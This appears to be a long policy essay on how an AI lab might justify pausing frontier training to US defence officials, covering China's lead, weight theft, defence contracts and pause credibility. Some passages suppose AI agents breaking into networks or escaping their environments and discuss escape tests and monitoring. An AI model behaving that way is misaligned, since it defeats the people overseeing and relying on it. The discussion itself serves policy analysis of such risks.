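Much of the security work aims to prevent theft. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, the techniques that help it train better models. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is using Claude to help replace outside suppliers' software with its own. For alignment, the company is improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it now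 assesses whether the algorithm would make models less safe or harder to monitor. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run the models, and more than 100 others are following.

Anthropic also promised to experiment with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which its researchers will not use the new model to make later models more capable. They may use it for security, alignment and safety research once the company has cleared it for internal use. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on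 every frontier lab. techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research, and that Amodei does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs use the new model.

Separately, Anthropic held back general release because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It limited internal use because it wanted to continue testing one model and strengthen its controls before employees used it freely. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both explanations but treats the six weeks as a delay in release. An official who read only that article would have thought Anthropic was holding back a finished model for six weeks, when it was delaying a model it had not begun to train.

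| What Anthropic did | Reason it gave | Link to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining until January | Security of the weights, and alignment | Direct for security, weak for alignment |
| Built restricted clusters | Theft of weights and research secrets | Direct |
| Paused general release | Misuse classifiers below standard | Partial, since hostile states are among the possible misusers |
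| Limited internal use of one model | More testing, monitoring and controls | Weak |
| Adopted a 14-day wait | Slowing recursive self-improvement | Weak |

Only the security measures closely follow the adversary argument, and the table doesn't list distillation as a reason. Anthropic's October prospectus gave a narrower explanation. In the passage that techtrenches.dev quotes, the company said it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and partisan account, describes the filing in the same way. By the end of November, Anthropic was also giving alignment as a purpose of the delay. Both may have been reasons from the start, since a passage about risks to investors doesn't have to list every motive. But an official who read both documents might reasonably ask which reason will determine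 when training begins.

Amodei mostly cites authoritarian states as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. His policy for China is to seek coordination on safety while keeping export controls. In a footnote, he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei answers the objection that China will catch up by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a big enough lead to allow reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to slow China down, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

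Amodei admits that slowing down uses up some of the lead, and he wants the government to replace what is lost by restraining China. This is more candid than telling a security agency that the pause itself strengthens the country, as a lab might. But to accept his argument, an official has to believe that the lead is large enough to give some of it up, and that the government can restrain China in time.

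### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier on average, based on public release dates, according to ChinaTalk. That probably understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out. ChinaTalk would add about two months to correct for this, though that figure is one writer's estimate. The bias is real, and a release hold makes it larger, because a lab that keeps a finished model private appears to lose ground on Epoch's measure even though it still has the model.

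The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, starts from computing power instead:

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should be worth a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 months for the Chinese labs. IFP bases this step on scarce evidence, such as the distillation experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.
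4. The remaining lead is about 6.5 months.

That is close to Epoch's seven months, but small changes in the assumptions would make the two estimates differ noticeably. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's conversion makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months. If each doubling were worth four months instead, the computing advantage would be worth 16 months and the remaining lead would be 9.5 months. The distillation figure could also easily be wrong by a couple of months.

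ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following the leaders. Chinese labs can buy training data and reinforcement learning environments cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price. They can also copy techniques that researchers publish or talk about, and benefit from whatever spies steal. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs keep up by using their computers more efficiently, as some people argue, because labs with more computing power can run more experiments, and American labs can copy Chinese innovations too.

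The true gap may also be narrower than any of these estimates. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November, is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one commercial index. One index is weak evidence against an average over many models, and it doesn't cover what American labs have not released. Still, an official is likely to cite a result like this in a meeting about a pause.

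Distillation and the other benefits of following could reduce how much of its lead the United States loses in a pause. If Chinese labs depend on American models, they slow down when those models arrive later. In one scenario ChinaTalk considers, American labs hold new models back for another six months. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. If the government limited computing power or automated research instead, ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

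Those scenarios assume that the American labs slow down together. When only one lab holds back a model, Chinese developers can distil from its competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so Chinese developers could study those even though Anthropic had held back its own model from general release. A lab that holds back a model alone protects only the capabilities in which that model is better than the best one still on sale.

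### What one lab's pause costs the country

Because a domestic rival can take over as the country's best lab, the national lead falls by no more than the length of the leader's pause (*d* months) or its margin over that rival (*g* months), whichever is smaller:

loss ≤ min(*d*, *g*)

The loss can be even smaller, because the paused lab may continue other research and foreign labs may slow down without new models to copy.

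Anthropic's six weeks make *d* about 1.4 months. The margin *g* is much harder to estimate, because Amodei's "few months" is vague and capability indexes leave a wide range. Suppose the best score on an index rises by 12 points a year and the leader is two points ahead, which gives it a two-month margin. If each lab's score could be wrong by one point in either direction, the real margin could be anything from zero to four months. The table below uses three illustrative margins, starts from Epoch's seven-month national lead, and adds a four-month pause for comparison.

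| Leader's margin over its domestic rival | National lead after six weeks | National lead after four months | Leader's own position after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months | 4 months behind the rival |
| 1 month | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months behind |
| 3 months | 5.6 months | 4 months | 1 month behind |

The lab can use these numbers to reassure an official who fears that any pause will let China win the race, but the official can also use them to judge how much the government would lose by switching to a rival. The margin *g* limits what the country loses from the pause, and it is also the capability an agency gives up by switching. If the lab is three months ahead, a switch means using a model about three months less advanced. After a six-week pause, the difference is only 1.6 months. So a lab that plays down the harm from its pause because a rival is close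 behind also gives the government a reason to think it can do without the lab.

The lab can partly answer this by pointing out that its weights would be just as valuable to a foreign state if no agency bought its models, so officials have a reason to stay on good terms with the people guarding them. A lab that has lost its government business may also lose contact with the agencies that could warn it about spies. This is a good reason for the government to keep helping with security, but a weaker reason to renew a contract, since officials can share intelligence with a lab and still buy from somebody else.

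#### When does better security repay the delay?

Suppose a theft would wipe out the whole seven-month lead, and a six-week pause shortens it by 1.4 months. Measured only in months of lead, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.4 ÷ 7). That is a large reduction for six weeks of work, although the improvements will also protect later models.

The case is weaker if a domestic rival is easy to steal from, because a spy who can't get the best model can take the second best. The lead left to protect is then only the paused lab's margin over that rival. If that margin were three months, the pause would have to lower the chance of theft by about 47 percentage points (1.4 ÷ 3). If it were under six weeks, no reduction in the chance of theft could make up for the lost lead, since the rival would catch up before the pause ended. Amodei described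 the 18,000 security issues as representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry, so Anthropic's rivals may well be as exposed as it was.

This calculation leaves out the damage a thief could do with a stolen model, which may matter more to the NSA than a lead of a month or two. A pause over the risk of theft is therefore easiest to defend when the model itself would be dangerous, for instance because it can break into well-defended networks, or when rival labs are also securing their weights.

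Tighter export controls could in principle make up for the delay. By IFP's conversion, cutting Chinese labs' computing power by a quarter would add about 1.3 months to the American lead, nearly as much as Anthropic's six-week delay could take away. This gives some support to Amodei's pairing of slower development with tougher controls. But new controls would not have their full effect for some time, because Chinese labs could keep using the chips they already have.

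#### How long is a six-week delay?

The delay may also set progress back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models its effect for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the median result, postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. If Anthropic observed it throughout the period in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty.

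If these estimates are even roughly right, an official worried about China should be more concerned about the 14-day wait than about the pretraining delay. The wait is also much harder to justify as protection against theft. The lab's messages conflict as well, since it wants to tell officials that it has lost a few days and the public that it has made a serious sacrifice. Amodei has already called six weeks "very substantial" in print.

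### How the argument can backfire

An official may agree that the model is a strategic asset and conclude that the government should control it. The White House already had some reason to think this way in June, when it used export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a lab then says that foreign spies are after its next model, officials could extend such controls to its research, restrict which foreign employees may work on it, or insist that it train on government-approved computers. Some of these measures might improve security, but they could also cause the lab to lose many of its researchers and give officials a say in when training restarts.

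Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including ones that a lab uses only internally. But in a passage that Lifland quotes, he wants this done through a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Officials acting on a threat from China are likely to prefer secrecy and speed. A lab that relies on the adversary argument could easily end up with a government that can block its models without following such a process.

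The argument also works only while the risk of theft is a good reason to wait. Suppose Anthropic's restricted clusters are ready in January and an outside team fails to break into them. An official who supported the pause because of spies will then expect training to begin. If the company still has doubts about alignment, it will have to explain why its reason for the delay has changed. Anthropic avoided the worst of this problem by citing both security and alignment, so it could extend the delay beyond January for either reason without raising suspicion.

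A more serious risk is that officials will offer help with the wrong problem if the lab is really worried about misalignment but talks about China because they find that easier to accept. The NSA can advise on hardening a cluster or watch for foreign intruders, but neither would stop a model from ignoring its instructions. Some officials might conclude that a secure government facility is the safest place to continue the training run. The lab would then have to refuse an offer that met every concern it had mentioned. It could also lose its credibility if an internal document about the real reason leaked.

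Justifying the halt mainly by the threat of Chinese theft could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Amodei wants democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, though without being naive. According to Infobae, he suggested in his September essay a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT treaties that limited Soviet and American nuclear missiles. He thought this was at the very edge of what was possible. Lifland considers such cooperation close to essential, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. A pause that American labs describe as a way to stay ahead of China would be a poor way to show that.

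This disagreement affects how a lab should talk about its pause. If a few months of better security and alignment work are enough, a lab can describe China as a rival and give up part of the lead. If the work will take years, as Lifland believes, the lead will run out before it is finished, and the lab will need officials to think of China as a possible partner. The Trump administration has shown some interest in both positions, so a lab doesn't have to assume that it will accept only arguments hostile to China.

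### Does the wording change minds?

The best test would be to give procurement officials descriptions of a pause that differ only in the reason given for it, and ask whether they would renew the lab's contract. Research on other subjects offers only indirect guidance. In a 2012 experiment, Teresa Myers and colleagues had Americans read one of three news articles about climate change, which stressed its risks to the environment, public health or national security. The public health article was the most likely to produce feelings that go with support for action. The national security article may have backfired by angering people who already doubted climate change. Defence staff might well respond differently to a security argument than these members of the public did. Still, the experiment suggests that sceptics don't always welcome an argument that appeals to something they value, and may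 feel that somebody is trying to manipulate them.

The events of 2026 point weakly the other way. Officials reacted fairly calmly when OpenAI delayed Astra over its cyber capabilities, but scornfully to warnings about catastrophe. Freedom Bunker reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Amodei had no business running Anthropic if he really believed frontier AI could end humanity. Sacks probably would not have said that about a company that postponed a model to protect it from spies. But these cases differ in much more than their wording. The companies had different relations with the government, and Astra's cyber capabilities were easier to demonstrate than the risk of catastrophe.

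The theft argument may become more persuasive as other ways of copying American models become harder. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggests that American labs have made distillation much harder and that Chinese labs are starting to fall behind as a result. If so, Chinese labs have more reason to steal weights, and American officials have more reason to support a lab that pauses to protect its weights. He suspects that the political will for this is growing.

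A lab can use the adversary argument honestly by applying it only to the part of the pause that protects against adversaries. Anthropic could tell the NSA that pretraining will wait until outsiders have tried and failed to extract the weights from the new clusters, and until the model's training environments meet a stated alignment standard. An official who cares only about China can support the first condition and ignore the second. If the clusters pass their test first, officials will already know that the lab is still waiting to meet the alignment standard.

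## Continuing defence work during the pause

An official who cares more about reliable software than about China may accept a pause if the lab continues its existing defence work, even if they don't think the danger is real. Deciding what counts as existing defence work will be difficult, since officials will want a broad definition and some of the lab's staff will want a narrow one.

### What can continue

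The customer is a poor guide. The military might ask a lab for help with personnel records or for a model more capable than anything on sale, and a pause should stop only the new model. It is more useful to ask what the work uses. Defence work is non-frontier if it relies on models the lab has already deployed and leaves them no more capable in general than before. That covers four kinds of work:

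- **Running deployed models.** The agency goes on using the model it has for the tasks it already does.
- **Maintenance on classified networks.** Cleared staff fix faults, update the surrounding software and answer questions.
- **Finding and patching vulnerabilities.** An existing model searches the government's code for flaws, and engineers repair them.
- **Narrow training.** The lab teaches an existing model an agency's vocabulary or document formats without improving it at anything else.

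Anthropic's November delay would have passed this test easily, because it did not change the availability of the company's current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Maintenance raises no safety concerns but has become legally awkward. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates as a way of influencing Claude. A lab can reduce this worry by letting the agency test and install each update itself and keep the previous version as a backup, though security fixes will then arrive more slowly.

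Narrow training is harder to verify, because practice at one skill often improves others. The lab should run the same broad set of tests before and after the training. If the model has become clearly better at tasks the customer never mentioned, the training was not narrow.

### Tuning a model for the military

"Tuning" can mean writing better instructions for a model and connecting it to an agency's tools, which is ordinary deployment, or changing the model's weights, which is training. A lab that has stopped reinforcement learning can't honestly say it has paused if it still uses that technique for a military customer.

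Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) relays a Financial Times story that shows how blurred the line between supporting a model's use and improving the model can get. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA, helping the agency use Mythos and customise it for specialised applications. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers assisted in live operations. If the engineers customised Mythos only by writing instructions, they added little to what it could do. If they trained it to break into particular kinds of network, the training was narrow but strengthened the skill that had led Anthropic to withhold the model.

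So another condition is that tuning must not add to the danger that led to the pause. If a lab paused because of its models' hacking skills, it should not train them to hack better for anyone. A lab worried that spies might steal its weights has to consider that each tuned copy is another set of weights to guard.

A less obvious problem is that the model may refuse government requests. The D.C. Circuit cited occasions when Claude had done so, although Anthropic later resolved them. An agency will see a refusal as a fault and expect the lab to train the model to stop. That is reasonable for a task the contract plainly allows, provided the lab checks that the training hasn't also made the model more willing to help with everything else.

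### Giving an agency a withheld model

A lab can continue defence work during a pause if it withheld the model over misuse, but not if it doubts that it can control the model. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal site mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses risky requests or passes them to other Claude models, while Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted users.

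Vetting can fail, though. The OECD's incident database entry *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised people accessed Mythos through a contractor.

A lab may be able to share what a model finds without sharing the model. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026). The NSA named neither the companies nor the discoveries, so it is unclear whether any came from a withheld model. A pausing lab could run its model in isolation and give the agency a list of the flaws the model finds, unless the lab has also stopped using the model internally.

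| Defence work | When pretraining stops | When RL or internal use stops | When public release stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and maintaining a deployed model | Compatible | Compatible, unless that model has the same fault | Compatible |
| Patching with an existing model | Compatible | Compatible if a person approves its actions | Compatible |
| Changing an existing model's weights | Compatible if narrow | Conflicts if it uses the halted methods | Compatible if narrow |
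| Supplying a withheld model | Compatible if it is already trained and secure | Usually conflicts | Compatible if misuse is the only concern |

### How the NSA kept Mythos

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale when it announced the model in April, citing the large increase in capabilities in its system card. It instead offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which was meant to help defenders repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. In a passage Willison quotes, the company said it planned to develop better safeguards on a less dangerous model and eventually give its users access to models of Mythos's class.

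About 40 organisations had access to Mythos at first, and Anthropic named 12 of them. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations. The NSA's parent department was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Reuters could not immediately verify Axios' report, but later reporting supports it. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, still lacked access on 21 April, although Anthropic had briefed it.

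The White House soon rejected a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials worried about security and thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Presumably they did not want government users to wait behind the new ones. Glasswing expanded anyway on 2 June, to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) says Glasswing's partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

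Later in June, the administration's export controls cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, which the Pentagon's ban had not done. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the agency may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements. An American official reportedly said that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, lost access because their authority to use the model came through Glasswing. An agency that gets a model through a lab's special programme can lose it when the programme's terms change.

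#### The letter to contractors

*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the fullest account of what followed. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors that they would risk all their Pentagon business unless they removed Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month, it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for the time being, but warned that the guidance could change again depending on the litigation. A Pentagon official insisted that the reversal was temporary and the purge absolute.

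The NSA was meanwhile using Mythos, on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government said that ending its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

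The department told MeriTalk in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). But when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said only that it did not use it for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. He had earlier called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer to CNBC does not rule out that the NSA's work continued.

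### How dependence affects a pause

Mythos seems to have protected Anthropic's access to the NSA, which needed something no other supplier then offered. Dependence less clearly explains the Air Force's reversal. The Times attributes the reversal to Hegseth's wish to punish Anthropic without harming the military, but the Air Force referred to the court case, and its lawyers may just have been cautious.

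Earlier events show that defence work gives a lab only limited protection. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in February, Claude was the only model on its classified networks, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The military used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began the same weekend. This reliance did not prevent the ban, though it probably explains the six-month phase-out, which gave Anthropic time. Anthropic won an exemption because it had a capability that nobody else offered.

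Dependence also gives officials a reason to oppose the next halt. The official who spoke of unilateral disarmament was talking about losing a model the government already had, but an agency that plans its operations around Mythos will soon plan around its successor too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that some officials credited Anthropic with much of an American lead of 6 to 12 months in using AI for defence. An official who believes that will see a delay to Anthropic's next model as holding back further American gains in defence.

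Defence officials have resisted the idea of a pause before. When thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, opposed a pause at his department or in the intelligence community. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that he feared giving up leadership in AI to China or Russia. The department depended much less on any one lab's models then. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) complains that private labs now have an effective veto over how the country uses AI, and lists sudden disruption among the dangers.

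Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, made a more moderate case in The New York Times during the February dispute. He thought the government could reasonably insist on access to Claude until a competitor had a comparable product, which he expected soon. His reasoning supports a claim to an existing model, but not to one the lab has not trained. A lab can make this explicit in its contracts by promising to support the current model without promising a successor by any date.

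Officials may also respond to dependence by buying from more suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because none of its work depended on a single language model. A department with several suppliers has less reason to fight one lab's pause, but it can also drop that lab more easily.

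### How long an old model stays useful

A deployed model can lose its lead quickly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Mythos by early May, about a month after Mythos was announced. Yet the NSA was still using Mythos in August. The agency may have valued the customised version and the people who came with it. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5 by then, whereas a lab in a long pause would have no new version to offer.

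Suppose a model is *g* months ahead of its best rival, and an agency will tolerate being *s* months behind before it switches. The agency stays for about *g* + *s* months. If *g* is one and *s* is three, the lab has four months to deliver something better. A lab that planned to release its next model in three months would be safe, but a six-week delay would move the release to about 4.4 months, and the agency might leave. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a short pause could matter to a customer who was already waiting.

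The Pentagon is probably becoming less willing to tolerate an outdated model. It needed more than six months to move most of its classified work away from Anthropic, even under a hostile order, but now that it has several suppliers, it can add a model much faster. An official told the Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Michael claimed in September that military users of Maven, a targeting and intelligence system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He had a strong motive to say so, but users would plausibly prefer a newer model.

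How quickly a model becomes outdated also depends on the task. A model that summarises maintenance reports will be nearly as useful next year, but the usefulness of one that protects networks depends on what attackers have, and Chinese open models are only months behind on cyber tasks. The NSA could therefore lose interest in an old Mythos within a year, even if the model itself got no worse.

A lab can slow this decline without training anything. One official told DefenseScoop, Vincent's publication, that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, lacked agents and programming access. So an agency may benefit more from better tools around an existing model than from a newer model. Better tools can also make the model more capable, so the lab should test the whole system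 again before delivering it.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the best-known case of a technology company stopping military AI work. The Pentagon had started Maven the year before to detect objects in drone footage automatically, and Google supplied image-recognition software and expertise. After the work became public, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019.

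A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to continue working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

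The promise of other work did not satisfy officials. In March 2019, nine months after the decision and as the contract was expiring, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. This was effectively a backlash over competitiveness, but no ban followed. Trump met Pichai later that month and announced that Pichai was committed to the American military.

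Other companies took over the work, most notably Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System grew out of the project. The system later used Claude, until the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models there too. Google eventually returned to defence work. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

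Google stopped a military use that its staff considered wrong and kept improving its models, which is nearly the reverse of what a pausing lab would do here. The case is still useful because nine months' notice let the Pentagon replace Google without an interruption, which may be why officials only complained. It also shows that Google could return to defence work, although Palantir kept Maven.

### Which work to continue

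A lab could keep running everything it has already deployed. Officials then don't have to learn new rules, and the lab avoids repeating Anthropic's February quarrel over limits on use. This is probably the best choice for most pauses. The main exception is when a deployed model has the same fault that caused the pause. For example, if the lab has stopped RL because its agents break into other networks, it should require a person to approve the deployed agents' actions, or withdraw the agents from tasks where nobody can approve them.

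Patching reduces harm even if someone else releases a dangerous model, and staff will find it easier to accept continuing only defensive work. But defensive work is hard to separate from offensive work, because a search for flaws to repair also finds flaws to exploit. The NSA was using Mythos for both purposes. Officials would also see a defence-only rule as a new restriction. In November Michael was still complaining about limits on battlefield management and weapons development, which go beyond the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on. A lab should choose this option only if its contracts already separate defensive from offensive work. Otherwise it will be fighting over the pause and usage limits at the same time.

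Setting an end date for support suits a lab that doubts whether its deployed model is safe or wants to leave defence work altogether. As with Maven, advance notice lets the agency prepare, but it also gives rivals a deadline for preparing a replacement. A lab that wants to continue defence work should instead promise a minimum period of support, for example until six months after a successor to the current model is available. The agency can then plan for a long pause without the lab committing to when the pause will end.

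### Objections from staff and the public

The lab can justify supplying the military during the pause if it applies the same rule to every customer. The pause concerns what the next model might do, so a hospital that uses a deployed model keeps it, and so does the Air Force. Many people will think it inconsistent to call AI too dangerous to develop further while supplying it to an army, but ending the military's service would not make the next model any safer.

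This answer fails if an agency gets something that other customers can't have. Anthropic withheld Mythos because attackers could misuse it, and presented Glasswing as a defensive project. If the Financial Times is right, Anthropic's engineers also helped the NSA prepare to attack foreign networks. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has confirmed this. One argument for such help is that the NSA acts under legal authority and America's adversaries will have similar tools before long. But that is a case for arming one side, and a lab that relies on it should say so instead of calling the work defence. Exceptions like this can also make the pause less believable.

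Staff may object, more practically, that defence work takes people and computers away from the safety work that justifies the pause. So far, the half a dozen engineers at the NSA are few compared with the more than 100 whom Anthropic was moving to safety and security in November. A large tuning project during a six-week halt would be harder to excuse.

Other critics object to the military work itself. Postponing pretraining would not satisfy someone who thinks Anthropic's Claude should have had no part in choosing targets in Iran. But a lab can't ignore this objection, because the employees who most want a pause may also be the ones most opposed to military work. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development, and Google's experience shows that a few thousand employees can put a lot of pressure on a company. A lab would be wise to tell its staff which defence work will continue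 before it tells the public, and to let them decline to work on it.

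## Judging whether the concessions have weakened the pause

A lab that briefs officials early, talks about Chinese spies and goes on serving the military may keep its government business while stopping very little of its work. A concession is anything the lab does or leaves running to keep officials' support. Concessions dilute the pause if they undermine its safety effect or its credibility. Employees, legislators and rival labs all have reasons to look for dilution, but most of them see only what the lab chooses to announce.

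### Four questions for an outside judge

An outsider who wants to know whether a pause still amounts to much can ask:

1. Which growth in capability has stopped?
2. Who decides when the work resumes?
3. Did the lab state the conditions for resuming beforehand?
4. Does the exempted work use or improve the paused model?

A pause announcement usually names a stage of training that will stop, but that isn't enough to pause capability work, because the lab can move the idle chips to another model. The best evidence is the lab's computing records, which show how much computing power each frontier run received before and during the pause. An evaluator can also run a broad set of tests on copies of the model saved at the start and end of the pause. If the later copy does better, the model's capabilities grew. Neither method detects better training techniques that researchers develop during the pause,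 and Anthropic expects to use such techniques to recover some of the time lost to its November delay.

Anyone judging the pause needs to know which person or committee can order a restart, and whether any agreement gives anyone else a say. An outside evaluator who can object makes an early restart less likely, while an agency waiting for the next model may make one more likely. By default the lab decides alone. OpenAI, for example, has promised to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing "would pose an unacceptable safety risk", which leaves the company to judge what is unacceptable.

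Outsiders can check whether the lab has weakened its conditions if it recorded them in a dated document. Ideally the lab writes this document before the pause begins, and at the latest before it has the results it will judge itself by. Otherwise it can fit the conditions to whatever it has achieved. The document also needs a pass mark, such as no escapes in 10,000 attempts, because a lab can't fail a condition as vague as "better security". If the details would help an attacker, the lab can leave a sealed copy with an evaluator, who later compares it with what the lab did.

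Anyone judging whether exempted work has weakened the pause needs logs showing which model each job runs on and whether anything the job produces goes into training. Using a model and improving it are different dangers. If the lab paused because its model breaks out of its environment, running that model for an exempted customer carries the same risk, even without further training. If the lab paused because it fears what further training will produce, running the model is fairly harmless, but keeping records of the work may not be. A defence contract can supply thousands of difficult tasks with expert corrections, which the lab could train on once the pause ends.

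### Why a cheap pause is hard to believe

A lab that pauses wants people to believe that it takes the danger seriously, and whether they should depends partly on what it gives up by pausing. The economist Michael Spence made the underlying argument about education in 1973. Employers can infer ability from a degree, even one that teaches nothing useful, if less able people find it harder to get. Similarly, a pause can be evidence that a lab takes the danger seriously if pausing would be harder for a lab that doesn't.

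Suppose a sincere lab believes the danger is real and an insincere lab only wants a reputation for caution. The pause costs the sincere lab less, because it values the reduction in danger and would have done some of the safety work anyway. An observer can tell the two apart only if

cost to the sincere lab ≤ value of being believed < cost to the insincere lab

Let the costs be 5 and 9, and let being believed be worth 6 to either lab.

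| Situation | Cost to the sincere lab | Cost to the insincere lab | Who pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pause | 5 | 9 | Only the sincere lab |
| Lab removes 2 of backlash | 3 | 7 | Only the sincere lab |
| Lab also exempts 3 of work | 0 | 4 | Both |

Reducing the backlash by 2, perhaps by briefing officials early, doesn't weaken the signal, because the insincere lab would still lose 7 by pausing and gain only 6. Exempting work that accounts for another 3 cuts its loss to 4, so it pauses too, and an observer learns nothing about a lab's sincerity from seeing it pause.

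Removing backlash can also break the signal if the backlash was large enough. If it had made up 4 of each lab's original cost, removing all of it would have left costs of 1 and 5, and both labs would have paused. With these numbers, a lab can reduce its cost by anything less than 3 without breaking the signal. It should reduce backlash first, because exempting work leaves some of the danger in place.

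But too much backlash is no better. If officials were hostile enough to add 2 to each original cost, the costs would be 7 and 11, and neither lab would pause. A sincere lab in that position has to reduce the backlash before it can pause.

The model assumes that a lab can't cheat. In the original example, the insincere lab's cost of 9 consists of 2 for backlash and 7 for lost work. If it could secretly carry on half the work, its cost would fall to 5.5 and it would gain by announcing a pause. Checking the computing records therefore helps an honest lab as well as its critics.

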